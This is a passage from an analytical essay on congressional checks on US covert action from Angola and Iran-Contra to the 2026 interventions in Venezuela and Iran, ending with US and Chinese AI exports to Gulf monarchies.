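Eight days after that meeting the Senate ended the program, which the press had made a public issue. *The New York Times* had reported American aid to Angola in September, with little effect. In mid-December it revealed the scale of the operation and why Davis had resigned, and by then the South African invasion was known too. The CIA was also running out of money. *Time* reported that the agency had sent $25 million and had $8 million left, and Ford was seeking tens of millions more from the Pentagon's budget. Opponents in Congress could therefore stop the program by refusing him the money, without having to persuade him or prove that he had broken the law.

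Senator John Tunney, a California Democrat, attached a ban on aid to the warring parties to a $112 billion defense bill, which Ford could not veto without holding up the whole military budget. White House staff lobbied congressional leaders at the Christmas Ball, but on December 19 the Senate voted 54 to 22 for the ban, according to The Robert MacNeil Report's *Angola*. The House agreed on January 27, 1976, and Ford signed the bill on February 9, calling himself "deeply disappointed," according to the Office of the Historian. Tunney's amendment covered only the money in that bill, but in June Clark secured a lasting law that prohibited military aid to any Angolan group without express authorization from Congress.

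Many of the senators were thinking more of Vietnam than of Angola's right to govern itself. Ford accused them of abandoning the majority of Angolans to Soviet and Cuban intervention. He had a point, since Angolans had not elected the MPLA and no legislature constrained Leonid Brezhnev. But they had not elected Roberto or Savimbi either, and it is doubtful that more American money would have given them a choice. At the December 11 meeting, Colby answered "Nothing" when William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest aides, asked whether anything under discussion would be militarily significant.

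Kissinger looked for ways around the ban. He asked Iran and Saudi Arabia to send arms, which the United States would replace, through Zaire, and he hoped France would hire mercenaries. The Shah agreed but backed out when falling oil prices left him short of money, the Saudis were not interested, and the French could not pay for enough men. South Africa pulled out early in 1976, and the MPLA took over most of the country. Congress had ended the American operation, but the civil war continued, with interruptions, until 2002.

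### Nine years of the Clark amendment

The ban restrained officials more than its wording required. Robb writes that President Carter stopped all intelligence activities against the MPLA, but documents that Nedal and Schramm cite show the CIA under him working on propaganda against the Cuban troops in Angola. Stansfield Turner, the agency's director, was still unsure whether the law allowed any covert action there. In 1978 the White House quietly asked a few members of Congress about helping UNITA again, and somebody leaked the question to the press. A year later a National Security Council aide complained that the country, meaning Congress, had "hamstrung itself" in "a burst of moralistic zeal."

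Congress repealed the Clark amendment in 1985 after several failed attempts, with nearly a third of Democrats in favor. To win repeal, Reagan's officials had to argue openly for arming Savimbi, and the aid that followed was officially secret but barely concealed. Congress had not kept the United States out of Angola for good, but the outcome was closer to a success for the constitutional ideal, because elected legislators debated the war before the government returned to it.

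By then Congress had a permanent system for overseeing intelligence. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law cut the number of committees that had to be told about covert operations to these two, and let the president tell only eight congressional leaders in the most sensitive cases. This made leaks less likely but also weakened oversight, because leaks had played a large part in stopping the Angola operation in 1975.

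### Nicaragua and money Congress had not voted

In the 1980s the Reagan administration armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. In late 1982 Congress banned aid meant to overthrow that government, adopting an amendment by Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The administration continued the aid and said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador. In 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors without properly informing the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, the conservative Republican Barry Goldwater, was furious, and a second Boland amendment cut off all support for the Contras' war.

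Members of the National Security Council's staff, led by a Marine officer, Oliver North, then ran the war themselves. They raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors. They also secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, and passed some of the profits to the Contras. Kissinger had tried something similar with foreign governments in 1976, with less success. In August 1986 North deceived members of the House Intelligence Committee when they questioned him in person.

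The scheme collapsed that autumn after foreigners exposed it. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October and captured an American crewman, and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran a month later. Televised hearings followed in 1987. Prosecutors won several convictions, but appeals courts overturned those of North and his superior, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials in 1992. A 1991 law required presidents to approve covert operations in writing and forbade retroactive approval.

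### Counting speeches about the CIA

Nedal and Schramm argue that attention in Congress restrains presidents, with or without new rules. They collected about 1.8 million House and Senate floor speeches from 1945 to 1991 and picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence work. A topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted these speeches into ten subjects, one of which was the oversight of intelligence. They measured attention as the estimated share of all floor speeches each year that dealt with this subject. They used speeches rather than hearings because many hearings are secret, and because committees had few staff to organize them before the mid-1970s.

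They compared this measure with O'Rourke and Alexander Downes's list of known covert American attempts at regime change begun between 1947 and 1989. Three of their models estimate the odds that the United States would start an operation against a given country in a given year. The fourth uses a single figure for each year, the share of the world's countries in which the United States started an operation. A negative coefficient means that more attention was associated with fewer new operations.

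| Model | Observations | Coefficient on attention | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 5,050 | −0.754 | −2.69 |
| Adding American domestic politics | 5,050 | −0.731 | −2.29 |
| Adding features of the target country | 5,032 | −0.595 | −1.91 |
| One observation per year | 43 | −0.717 | −2.13 |

Nedal and Schramm describe attention as significant in every model, but in the third its t statistic falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, about 1.96 in either direction. That model also produced their most striking estimate, that a new operation was less than a third as likely when attention was near the top of its range as when it was near the bottom. The results weakened further when they averaged attention over two years, with t statistics of −1.51 and −1.74.

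Attention also has only one value per year, the same for Chile as for France, so the large number of observations amounts to about four decades of evidence. The paper adds a fourth model for this reason, but 43 observations can do little to separate the effect of Congress from that of détente or the memory of Vietnam. The paper avoids claiming that the statistics alone prove a cause.

I find the timing more persuasive. New operations declined from the late 1960s, before Hughes-Ryan, and increased in the 1980s, when many of the formal rules were still in force. The private record fits too. In June 1973, before Congress had passed any of the reforms but while a Senate subcommittee was investigating ITT's dealings in Chile, an American diplomat warned colleagues that the main risk of exposure for the CIA's program there was in Washington, not Santiago.

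The study's clearest effect was that an ongoing Soviet operation in a country raised the odds of an American one about four and a half times. Whether the country was a democracy made no statistically significant difference.

### Weak oversight and divided government

The political scientist Amy Zegart is more critical of Congress. Voters rarely reward legislators for expertise in intelligence, few interest groups care about the subject, and the committees have trouble using their power over the budget. Zegart found that oversight stayed weak from the 1940s to the 1970s whichever party was in charge. Gregory Smith, by contrast, argued in 2019 that before the reforms of the mid-1970s presidents started fewer covert operations when the other party controlled Congress.

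Smith's explanation now looks weak. Nedal and Schramm found duplicate entries in the data, and several of the results disappeared after they corrected them. Eisenhower's record also fits the explanation poorly, because he authorized more covert attempts at regime change than any other Cold War president even though Democrats held both houses for six of his eight years. Zegart's argument about why Congress is usually passive is harder to dismiss. Angola supports much of it, since the six committees heard about the program in secret and let it continue. But Nedal and Schramm show that Congress can matter a great deal in the years when it does act.

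### What it took to stop the program

Congress succeeded in 1975 because three things happened together. Officials who thought the policy was wrong talked to reporters or resigned. Clark had followed Angola since the summer, so he knew what to ask when the story broke. And Ford needed a new appropriation at that moment. In the Iran-Contra affair, Congress had a clear law and many attentive members, but it did not appropriate the money, and for two years no insider told it the truth. It is an open question whether officials' dissent could still expose a policy if AI systems did their work.

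Attention also does not guarantee restraint. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, legislators from both parties pressed Reagan to send the Afghan rebels more weapons, and in 1986 he gave them American anti-aircraft missiles. When publicity threatens a covert operation, a president can give up the secrecy and still intervene. In the late 1980s, objections from the Senate Intelligence Committee helped block covert plans against Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler. In December 1989 Bush invaded Panama openly and met little resistance in Congress. The same thing happened on a larger scale in January 2026, when Donald Trump attacked Venezuela after months of public argument over war powers, as The Intercept's *How Congress Blew All Their Chances to Stop Trump’s War With Venezuela* (2026) recounts.

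## Venezuela and Iran in 2026: intervention with openly stated interests

Hours after American soldiers seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, Donald Trump publicly linked the intervention to oil, announcing that American oil companies would repair Venezuela's oil industry and "start making money for the country." In 1953, by contrast, a State Department official had advised against any public statement linking the change of government in Iran to oil.

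Eight weeks later he went to war with Iran. In both cases he spoke about American interests far more openly than Eisenhower or Nixon had. This removes much of the gap between public and private language that was revealing in Chile, but it does not show which motive mattered most, because a government can be frank about one aim and evasive about another. It can also still break principles it continues to profess.

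### The strategy of December 2025

The White House released its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) a month before the raid, on December 4, according to Lawfare. In it, the administration called the protection of core national interests "the sole focus of this strategy." It said it wanted good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" at odds with their traditions, and saw "nothing inconsistent or hypocritical" in this.

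For Latin America, the administration announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American warning that European powers should not extend their control in the Western Hemisphere. The United States would stop outside competitors from owning strategic assets there. It would demand sole-source contracts for American companies from the countries that depended on it most. The administration also listed the worldwide adoption of American technology and standards, particularly in AI, among its five core interests.

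The strategy still contains ideals. The administration cited the Declaration of Independence to support a "predisposition to non-interventionism," which it said should set a high bar for any intervention. It promised to defend the sovereign rights of nations. It also promised to oppose "anti-democratic restrictions on core liberties" in Europe and other democracies, especially allied ones, so an elected ally could expect more criticism from Washington than a friendly dictator.

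By then the administration had cut much of US support for democracy abroad. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office. The US Agency for International Development, which had paid for election monitors and independent newspapers as well as food and medicine, lost 83 percent of its programs and closed in July 2025. The administration also withheld money Congress had appropriated for the National Endowment for Democracy, until the Endowment sued and a federal judge ordered payment in August. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats not to comment on the fairness of foreign elections unless the US had a clear interest in doing so. Officials called much of the canceled aid wasteful or politically slanted. The cuts are stronger evidence of a change in policy than the strategy is, since a government that had changed only its rhetoric would have kept paying the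 election monitors.

### The raid on Caracas

Trump's campaign against Maduro began with covert action that he hardly tried to conceal. On October 15, 2025, after *The New York Times* reported that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela, he confirmed the authorization to reporters and gave drugs and migration as his reasons.

Before the raid on January 3, a CIA team was tracking Maduro's movements and American forces were bombing boats that they said carried drugs. In December they also began seizing tankers of Venezuelan oil. Some 150 aircraft took part in the raid, and about 80 people died, including 32 members of Cuba's armed forces and intelligence services.

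The United States formally justified the raid as a response to drug trafficking. American prosecutors charged Maduro with conspiring to import cocaine, and the American representative told the UN Security Council that the raid was a law enforcement operation against an indicted fugitive. Two facts weaken this explanation. The administration had described Maduro as the leader of a drug gang called the Cartel of the Suns, but the revised indictment used the name for a system of corrupt patronage instead of an organized group. Trump had also, a month before the raid, pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras whom an American jury had convicted of conspiring to import cocaine, so drug trafficking by a head of state was evidently not enough to make Trump an enemy.

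Trump gave oil at least as much attention. He said Venezuela had stolen American oil, assets and platforms, referring to its nationalizations. The large American oil companies reportedly had no warning of the raid, though Trump claimed to have spoken to oil companies beforehand. When he met executives on January 9, the head of ExxonMobil called Venezuela "uninvestable" under its existing laws. As in Iran in 1954, the American government seems to have been more eager for the oil than the companies were.

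Officials mentioned democracy least among their reasons, although they had a good case. After the presidential election of July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing the tallies. The opposition collected tally sheets showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won easily. González had run in place of the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, whom the authorities had barred.

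### Maduro's deputy instead of the opposition

Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president on January 5. At first she denounced his "kidnapping," but according to American officials she had told them in December that he needed to go. Most of Maduro's government stayed in place. Trump said that Machado lacked the support and respect to govern, a view influenced by a CIA analysis. In March the Trump administration told an American court that it recognized Rodríguez as Venezuela's only head of state.

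The choice of Rodríguez over Machado is better evidence of American priorities than the raid is. Machado was friendly to Washington, so this was not the choice it has often faced between a friendly strongman and an elected opponent. She praised the raid and had promised, at a business meeting in Miami that November, to open Venezuela's oil and gas to investors. Backing her camp would apparently have served democracy, alignment and commerce. Rodríguez, by contrast, had helped run the old government, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration had made her a "priority target" in 2022, though prosecutors never charged her.

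Panama in 1989 is the closest comparison. President George H. W. Bush sent troops to remove Manuel Noriega, another ruler under American indictment for drug offenses, who had refused to accept an opposition victory that May. The winner, Guillermo Endara, became president on the day of the invasion, as DW's *The checkered history of US regime change operations* (2026) recounts. But Bush had thousands of soldiers in Panama, and they destroyed its army. Venezuela is far larger, and its army was intact and might not have obeyed Machado. Putting González in office could have required the kind of occupation Trump wanted to avoid.

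The United States therefore most likely worked with Rodríguez because it was easier than replacing her. She could give orders that the army and the oil ministry would follow, and she knew that Trump was threatening a second attack. This explains the US decision in January better than its conduct during the rest of the year, when it had enormous influence over her and could have insisted on an election date.

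### Oil contracts before an election date

Rodríguez signed a law opening the oil industry to private companies on January 29, less than four weeks after the raid. The United States lifted sanctions, sold Venezuelan oil and controlled the proceeds, which passed $13 billion by autumn. According to *The New York Times*, the State Department also came to oversee Venezuela's finances and senior appointments. Rodríguez denies that any foreigner dictates her decisions, but Venezuela now looks very much like a client state.

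On August 28 Trump announced an agreement giving the United States majority control over 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil reserves. *The Washington Post* reported that a new joint venture, majority-owned by the United States, would hold 100-year contracts on the fields. The historian Gregory Brew, who plays down oil companies' influence in his work on the 1953 coup, compared the arrangement to the Anglo-Persian Oil Company's control of oil in Iran and Iraq a century ago. The gains may come slowly because many of the fields need huge investment and Venezuela still produces only about 1 percent of the world's oil.

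The US government was much less open about the money than about its interest in oil. It did not notify Congress before the raid, and no outside body supervised the oil proceeds. After the August deal, a Pentagon spokesman said the office involved could not take ownership stakes in private companies. It then emerged that the deal gave the Pentagon an option on up to 35 percent of its Venezuelan partner's parent company.

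Venezuela has not set an election date. Its constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president is permanently absent, but the supreme court ruled that Maduro's absence was temporary. On July 24 Trump said that the country was not ready to vote and that Rodríguez was doing "a fantastic job." Machado returned to Venezuela in October after about seven failed attempts, and soon afterward Rodríguez committed to holding elections, according to Bloomberg's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026).

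In November Rodríguez told *The New Yorker* that she had never wanted to take part in elections and did not know whether she would run, according to Mann (2026) in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*. By early December she and Machado were both campaigning. Cooperativa's *La desatada campaña presidencial de Delcy Rodríguez y Corina Machado* (2026) describes them as doing so without an electoral timetable or the approval of the United States, which in practice directs the process. Rodríguez now calls the capture of Maduro the start of a transformation, Lopez (2026) reports in *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*. Maduro is in a Brooklyn jail awaiting trial in June 2027.

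### Two attacks on Iran

On June 22, 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had started nine days earlier. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said the mission was not about regime change. Later that day Trump asked online why there should not be a regime change if Iran's rulers could not "make Iran great again." Two days later, with a ceasefire beginning, he said he did not want regime change because it would bring chaos. In the strategy published that December, the administration said Trump had secured peace in eight conflicts, including the one between Israel and Iran.

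In January 2026, during mass protests in Iran, Trump warned that he would hit the country "very hard" if its government killed more demonstrators. On February 28, after eight months of peace, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. DW reports that Trump initially said his goals were to end Iran's nuclear and conventional military threat and remove its clerical regime. On March 2, Hegseth said that this was "not a so-called regime change war."

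Hegseth's denial is hard to reconcile with Trump's words two days earlier. Officials may have disagreed, or they may have lowered their aims once it was clear that bombing would not bring down the government. The clerical system survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba has succeeded him as supreme leader of a republic founded by overthrowing a hereditary monarch. The photograph accompanying The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) shows Mojtaba's stenciled portrait on a wall in central Tehran.

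Washington then negotiated with that system. Vice President JD Vance led the American side at talks in Islamabad in April and later met Iranian officials in Switzerland, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire*. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It gave them an extendable 60 days to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear program and an end to American sanctions, as The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says* explains. Neither term would give Iranians more say over who governs them.

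The memorandum has not ended the fighting. Late in June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and the two sides exchanged strikes for days before agreeing to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). In November, after his party lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting, as Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. But ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that on December 7 the talks were stalled, the two sides were still trading strikes, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table."

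### The administration's defense and its critics

Rubio has made the best case for the administration's policy in Venezuela. He described three stages: stability, then economic recovery, then a political transition. On January 28 he told senators, "We want a Venezuela that has legitimate democratic elections." He admitted that the people in charge in Caracas would be unacceptable in the long term, but said the United States had to work with whoever controlled the government.

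Recent history gives this argument some force. In 2003 President George W. Bush promised a free Iraq after overthrowing Saddam Hussein. The occupation left Iraq's state institutions weak, which allowed militias and the Islamic State to grow. Venezuela has so far avoided this. By March 8 the authorities had released 621 of more than 800 political prisoners, and the legislature had passed an amnesty. Machado, who could not safely live in Venezuela a year ago, is campaigning there. Many Venezuelans celebrated Maduro's capture, and they had more reason to celebrate than the Guatemalans who lost their vote in 1954.

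Critics answer that the United States is repeating old mistakes and no longer apologizing for them. In a Brookings Institution commentary, Vanda Felbab-Brown calls the Trump Corollary essentially "neo-imperialist" and argues that refusing to apologize for past American behavior has long fed resentment and hampered American policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the raid a dangerous precedent.

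Robert Wright, writing in Nonzero shortly before the war with Iran, objected to blaming Trump alone. He listed American violations of the UN Charter under earlier presidents, including the invasions of Grenada, Panama and Iraq and the 1999 bombing of Serbia. He is right that unlawful force is not new, but some of these violations of sovereignty left elected governments behind. Grenada held elections the year after the invasion, and Panama got the president it had voted for. Venezuela is a real change from Panama in that respect.

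In *Stay Out of the Regime Change Business* (2020), published well before either attack, the political scientist Benjamin Denison raised a different objection. He argued that foreign rulers treat democracy programs as cover for regime change, and that local activists suffer most from the suspicion. Machado's career supports his argument. In 2003 a vote-monitoring group she had helped found took a grant from the National Endowment for Democracy, and Hugo Chávez's government prosecuted her for it. After the raid, Rodríguez said Machado would have to answer for calling for military intervention. Open talk of oil might have eased this suspicion by separating American force from American support for elections, but the administration had cut most of that support.

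### The four tests when officials name their motive

Neither Venezuela nor Iran was a democracy, so targeting them did not by itself put American ideals in conflict with American interests. But Trump stayed friendly with several of the many other governments that hold no free elections, including Saudi Arabia's absolute monarchy. Other factors explain the choice of targets better than repression does. Venezuela had oil, was a source of migrants to the United States and was close to Cuba, Russia and China. Iran had a nuclear program and was an enemy of Israel.

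In Venezuela, Trump chose to work with a successor from inside the old system, knowing her record. He did not choose Mojtaba Khamenei in Iran. Khamenei's rise is evidence of what bombing could not achieve, but it is little evidence of what Washington wanted.

The test of private language is the hardest to apply because the documents will stay secret for years. Reporters have relied on unnamed officials, who have their own reasons for talking. Public statements may also overstate self-interest. Trump has an incentive to exaggerate how much oil he has won because he has told voters that foreign policy should pay, just as Truman had an incentive to stress freedom. Some of Trump's officials may care more about Venezuelan democracy than he does, including Rubio, who called for it for years as a senator.

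When ideals and interests conflicted, the United States put its interests first in both countries. Venezuelans got an oil law in under a month but have waited eleven months without an election date. The US president had threatened Iran with war over the killing of protesters, but was soon prepared to lift sanctions in return for nuclear limits. Many people would consider that a fair exchange for ending a war, and Iran's rulers would hardly have agreed to free elections. In Venezuela, though, Washington controls the government's income, so Rubio's promise can be tested fairly simply. It will look sincere if the United States presses for a vote that Machado could win and accepts the result even if she renegotiates the oil contracts.

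### What hypocrisy is worth

Trump's candor has some advantages. Americans learned right away that oil was a motive, without waiting decades for declassified files, and could argue about it immediately. On January 8 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution barring further military action in Venezuela without congressional approval. The resolution failed six days later, after two Republicans switched their votes and Vance broke a tie. Venezuelans also know who controls their oil money, whereas Japanese voters in 1958 did not know that the CIA was paying some of their politicians.

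But hypocrisy can restrain people too. The political theorist Jon Elster called this its "civilizing force". Speakers who must justify themselves by shared principles find it awkward to abandon those principles when they become inconvenient. Because the United States still professed its principles in 1970, Viron Vaky could tell Kissinger that intervening in Chile violated them. Reagan's 1982 speech on democracy gave a similar argument to critics of dictators friendly to the United States.

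This restraint seems to have been modest. Vaky lost the argument, and professed ideals more often led officials to hide interventions than to forgo them. The ideals mattered most when somebody outside the White House could enforce them, as Congress did over Chile and Angola. In the later 1980s they also helped officials such as George Shultz turn American policy against Pinochet.

An official writing a memorandum like Vaky's today, to urge an early election in Caracas, would find little support in the 2025 strategy. Its language on sovereignty could be used to argue against the raid, but not for an election. Machado can still quote Rubio's words to the Senate, which are useful to her only because he thought it necessary to say them.

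The loss also weakens American criticism of other countries. In the strategy, the White House described the "outsized influence of larger, richer, and stronger nations" as "a timeless truth of international relations." China's foreign minister told Southeast Asian governments much the same thing in 2010. American diplomats will find it harder to object the next time a Chinese foreign minister says it.

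## American and Chinese AI abroad since 2025

In December 2025, the Trump administration listed the worldwide adoption of American AI among its core interests. By then, American companies had been selling AI abroad for months with Washington's help, sometimes in the name of democracy. China exports AI too, much of it as models that anyone can download. These exports are the most direct evidence so far of what leading AI states spread along with their technology. They are weaker evidence about a state dominant in AI, because today's buyers can still use offers from one country to bargain with the other.

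### "Democratic AI" in Abu Dhabi

On May 7, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help foreign governments build data centers and offer their citizens customized versions of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). The company said it wanted to spread "democratic AI." It said this included people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, free competition, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control." Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

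OpenAI was open about its other aims. Its paper on the program's security listed three guiding principles: extending its lead in technology, promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI," and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that the company also needed foreign customers to make its enormous investments pay off.

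The first partner, announced two weeks later, was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court had sentenced 43 dissidents to life in prison in a mass trial. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the program as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships." The plan was to build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first fifth running in 2026, and to make ChatGPT available across the country.

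OpenAI never said its partners had to be democracies, and the program also includes Estonia, where students are testing a localized ChatGPT. But the Emirati deal is hard to reconcile with the company's own definition. G42, the firm building the site, belongs to the circle of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. A month after the deal, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) warned Europeans about authoritarian regimes and named China.

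### What Washington asked for

The American government's terms were more concrete. OpenAI's cluster is part of a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which Trump helped unveil in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures to prevent the diversion of American technology to third countries. The two governments would tighten checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and approved providers could use the computing power.

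In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, as MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* reports. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

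None of the published terms of Washington's agreement with the Emirates concerns human rights. In remarks quoted by The National (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement a milestone toward "US AI dominance" and did not mention democracy. Washington sought alignment and commercial advantage, and it asked for nothing that would change how the Emirates are governed.

Saudi Arabia received similar terms. In November 2025 the administration let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." That month Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed an AI memorandum alongside a defense agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic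 and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists future F-35 deliveries, nearly 300 tanks, and a Saudi pledge to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. The document says the memorandum protects American technology "from foreign influence" and does not mention censorship or political prisoners.

### A reward for help in a war

The chips arrived slowly. Some American defense and intelligence officials worried that China would gain access to the technology, according to Middle East Eye, and the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before approving sales. G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year. The first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips reached the country only in May 2026, when the Emirati ambassador to Washington told Americans, "We are not hedging," as The National (2026) reported.

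By then the UAE had joined the American side in the war with Iran. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the National University of Singapore's Middle East Institute (2026). Emirati officials had approached the White House about chips directly after the war began, The Jerusalem Post reports.

On July 10 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government, including its armed forces, buy advanced AI chips without a license. It extended the same treatment to G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced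 the change, gave the UAE's support for the war as a reason.

The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also cites trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment and the UAE's own controls on sensitive exports. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. The rule sets no human rights conditions, and it lets the Emirati government receive, without individual licenses, some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons. Licensing officials normally weigh the buyer's human rights record for goods in that category.

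Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) instead argues that Washington got too little for itself. The November security conditions no longer apply, and the UAE made no visible new concessions on China or Russia. The article also notes that Sheikh Tahnoon had paid half a billion dollars for a share in a cryptocurrency company started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase came before the November approvals, but that does not prove it caused them. If it did influence them, the deals served neither American ideals nor interests.

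The partnership has had drawbacks for the UAE too. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers there, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now plan to spread much of the campus across the country and put some of it underground. OpenAI still signed more agreements in November with Abu Dhabi's government, investors and energy companies, while funds in the region discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

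### If America does not sell, will China?

The usual defense of these deals is that the Gulf monarchies will buy AI from somebody. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). He thought a security agreement with inspections could deal with the risk that AI hardware would be diverted, since racks of it are "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (quoted in The National). The Middle East Institute (2026) also argued that the United States needs computing capacity in partner countries to stay ahead of China.

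This argument has some merit, since the UAE did agree to give up its Chinese AI ties, and a Chinese supplier would hardly have asked it to free its dissidents. But in June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. The Gulf states therefore had no comparable supplier for projects on this scale, which gave Washington considerable bargaining power. Washington used it to get investment and security commitments, and could presumably also have asked for the release of a few prisoners.

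Washington has also agreed to let companies sell AI chips to China. In August 2025 Trump said he would approve sales of certain chips if the makers paid the government 15 percent of the revenue, an arrangement that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, criticized as "pay-to-export." That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a 25 percent share. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. This may be sound strategy, but it makes the Gulf sales harder to present as part of a struggle against authoritarian AI.

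Some people in the industry have wanted stronger conditions. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a strategy in which democracies would use the benefits of AI to win other countries over. According to the publication Transformer, authoritarian states would have to become liberal democracies to share in those benefits. Nobody has tried this in the Gulf, and Anthropic accepted money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025.

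### A chatbot for the Emirati government

Supporters of engagement can also hope that American products will carry some American freedoms with them, and ChatGPT is a test of this. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version for the Emirati government that would take account of the local dialect, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

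OpenAI published its rules on such versions the same day, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It promised that no deployment would enable persecution or mass surveillance, that localization could change a chatbot's tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented," and that it would tell users when it had left something out for legal reasons.

These are real limits, and stricter than anything the American government asked for. But OpenAI made its promises about facts and disclosure for products it offers directly to consumers, so it is unclear whether they apply to the Emirati version, which is for officials. Ordinary Emiratis will still get the global ChatGPT, adjusted where local law prohibits certain content. Albergotti thinks governments will find chatbots much harder to control than social media, because people can coax them into ignoring restrictions or run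 uncensored models on their own machines. If so, some freedom may spread without anyone intending it.

### American values in the AI Action Plan

The administration set out its general policy in the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance." The plan calls for exporting the full range of American AI, from chips to standards, to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance," a phrase that includes no other condition for membership.

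The plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and for international rules that reflect those values and counter authoritarian influence. In domestic policy, it mainly associates these values with free speech and with removing what the administration regards as progressive bias. Trump signed an order the same day requiring the language models that federal agencies buy, but not those sold to other customers, to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion.

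A third document from that day, the order on exporting American AI, mentions values less than the plan does. Its goals are to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the winners can get federal loans and guarantees. They must obey export controls, but the order sets no conditions on the buyer's elections, censorship or surveillance.

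Drexel (2026), a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute who is friendly to American power, argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Washington has worked hard to spread its technology but has no clear idea of what democratic AI should be for. He adds that American values will not simply follow from a technical lead, pointing out that Americans designed the internet to be decentralized, yet China turned its part into a tool of censorship.

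### Beijing's proposals

Three days after the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China published its own action plan for global AI governance at the same event, and Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organization at a summit in South Korea that November. These proposals emphasize national sovereignty, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. In a 2023 initiative, China opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

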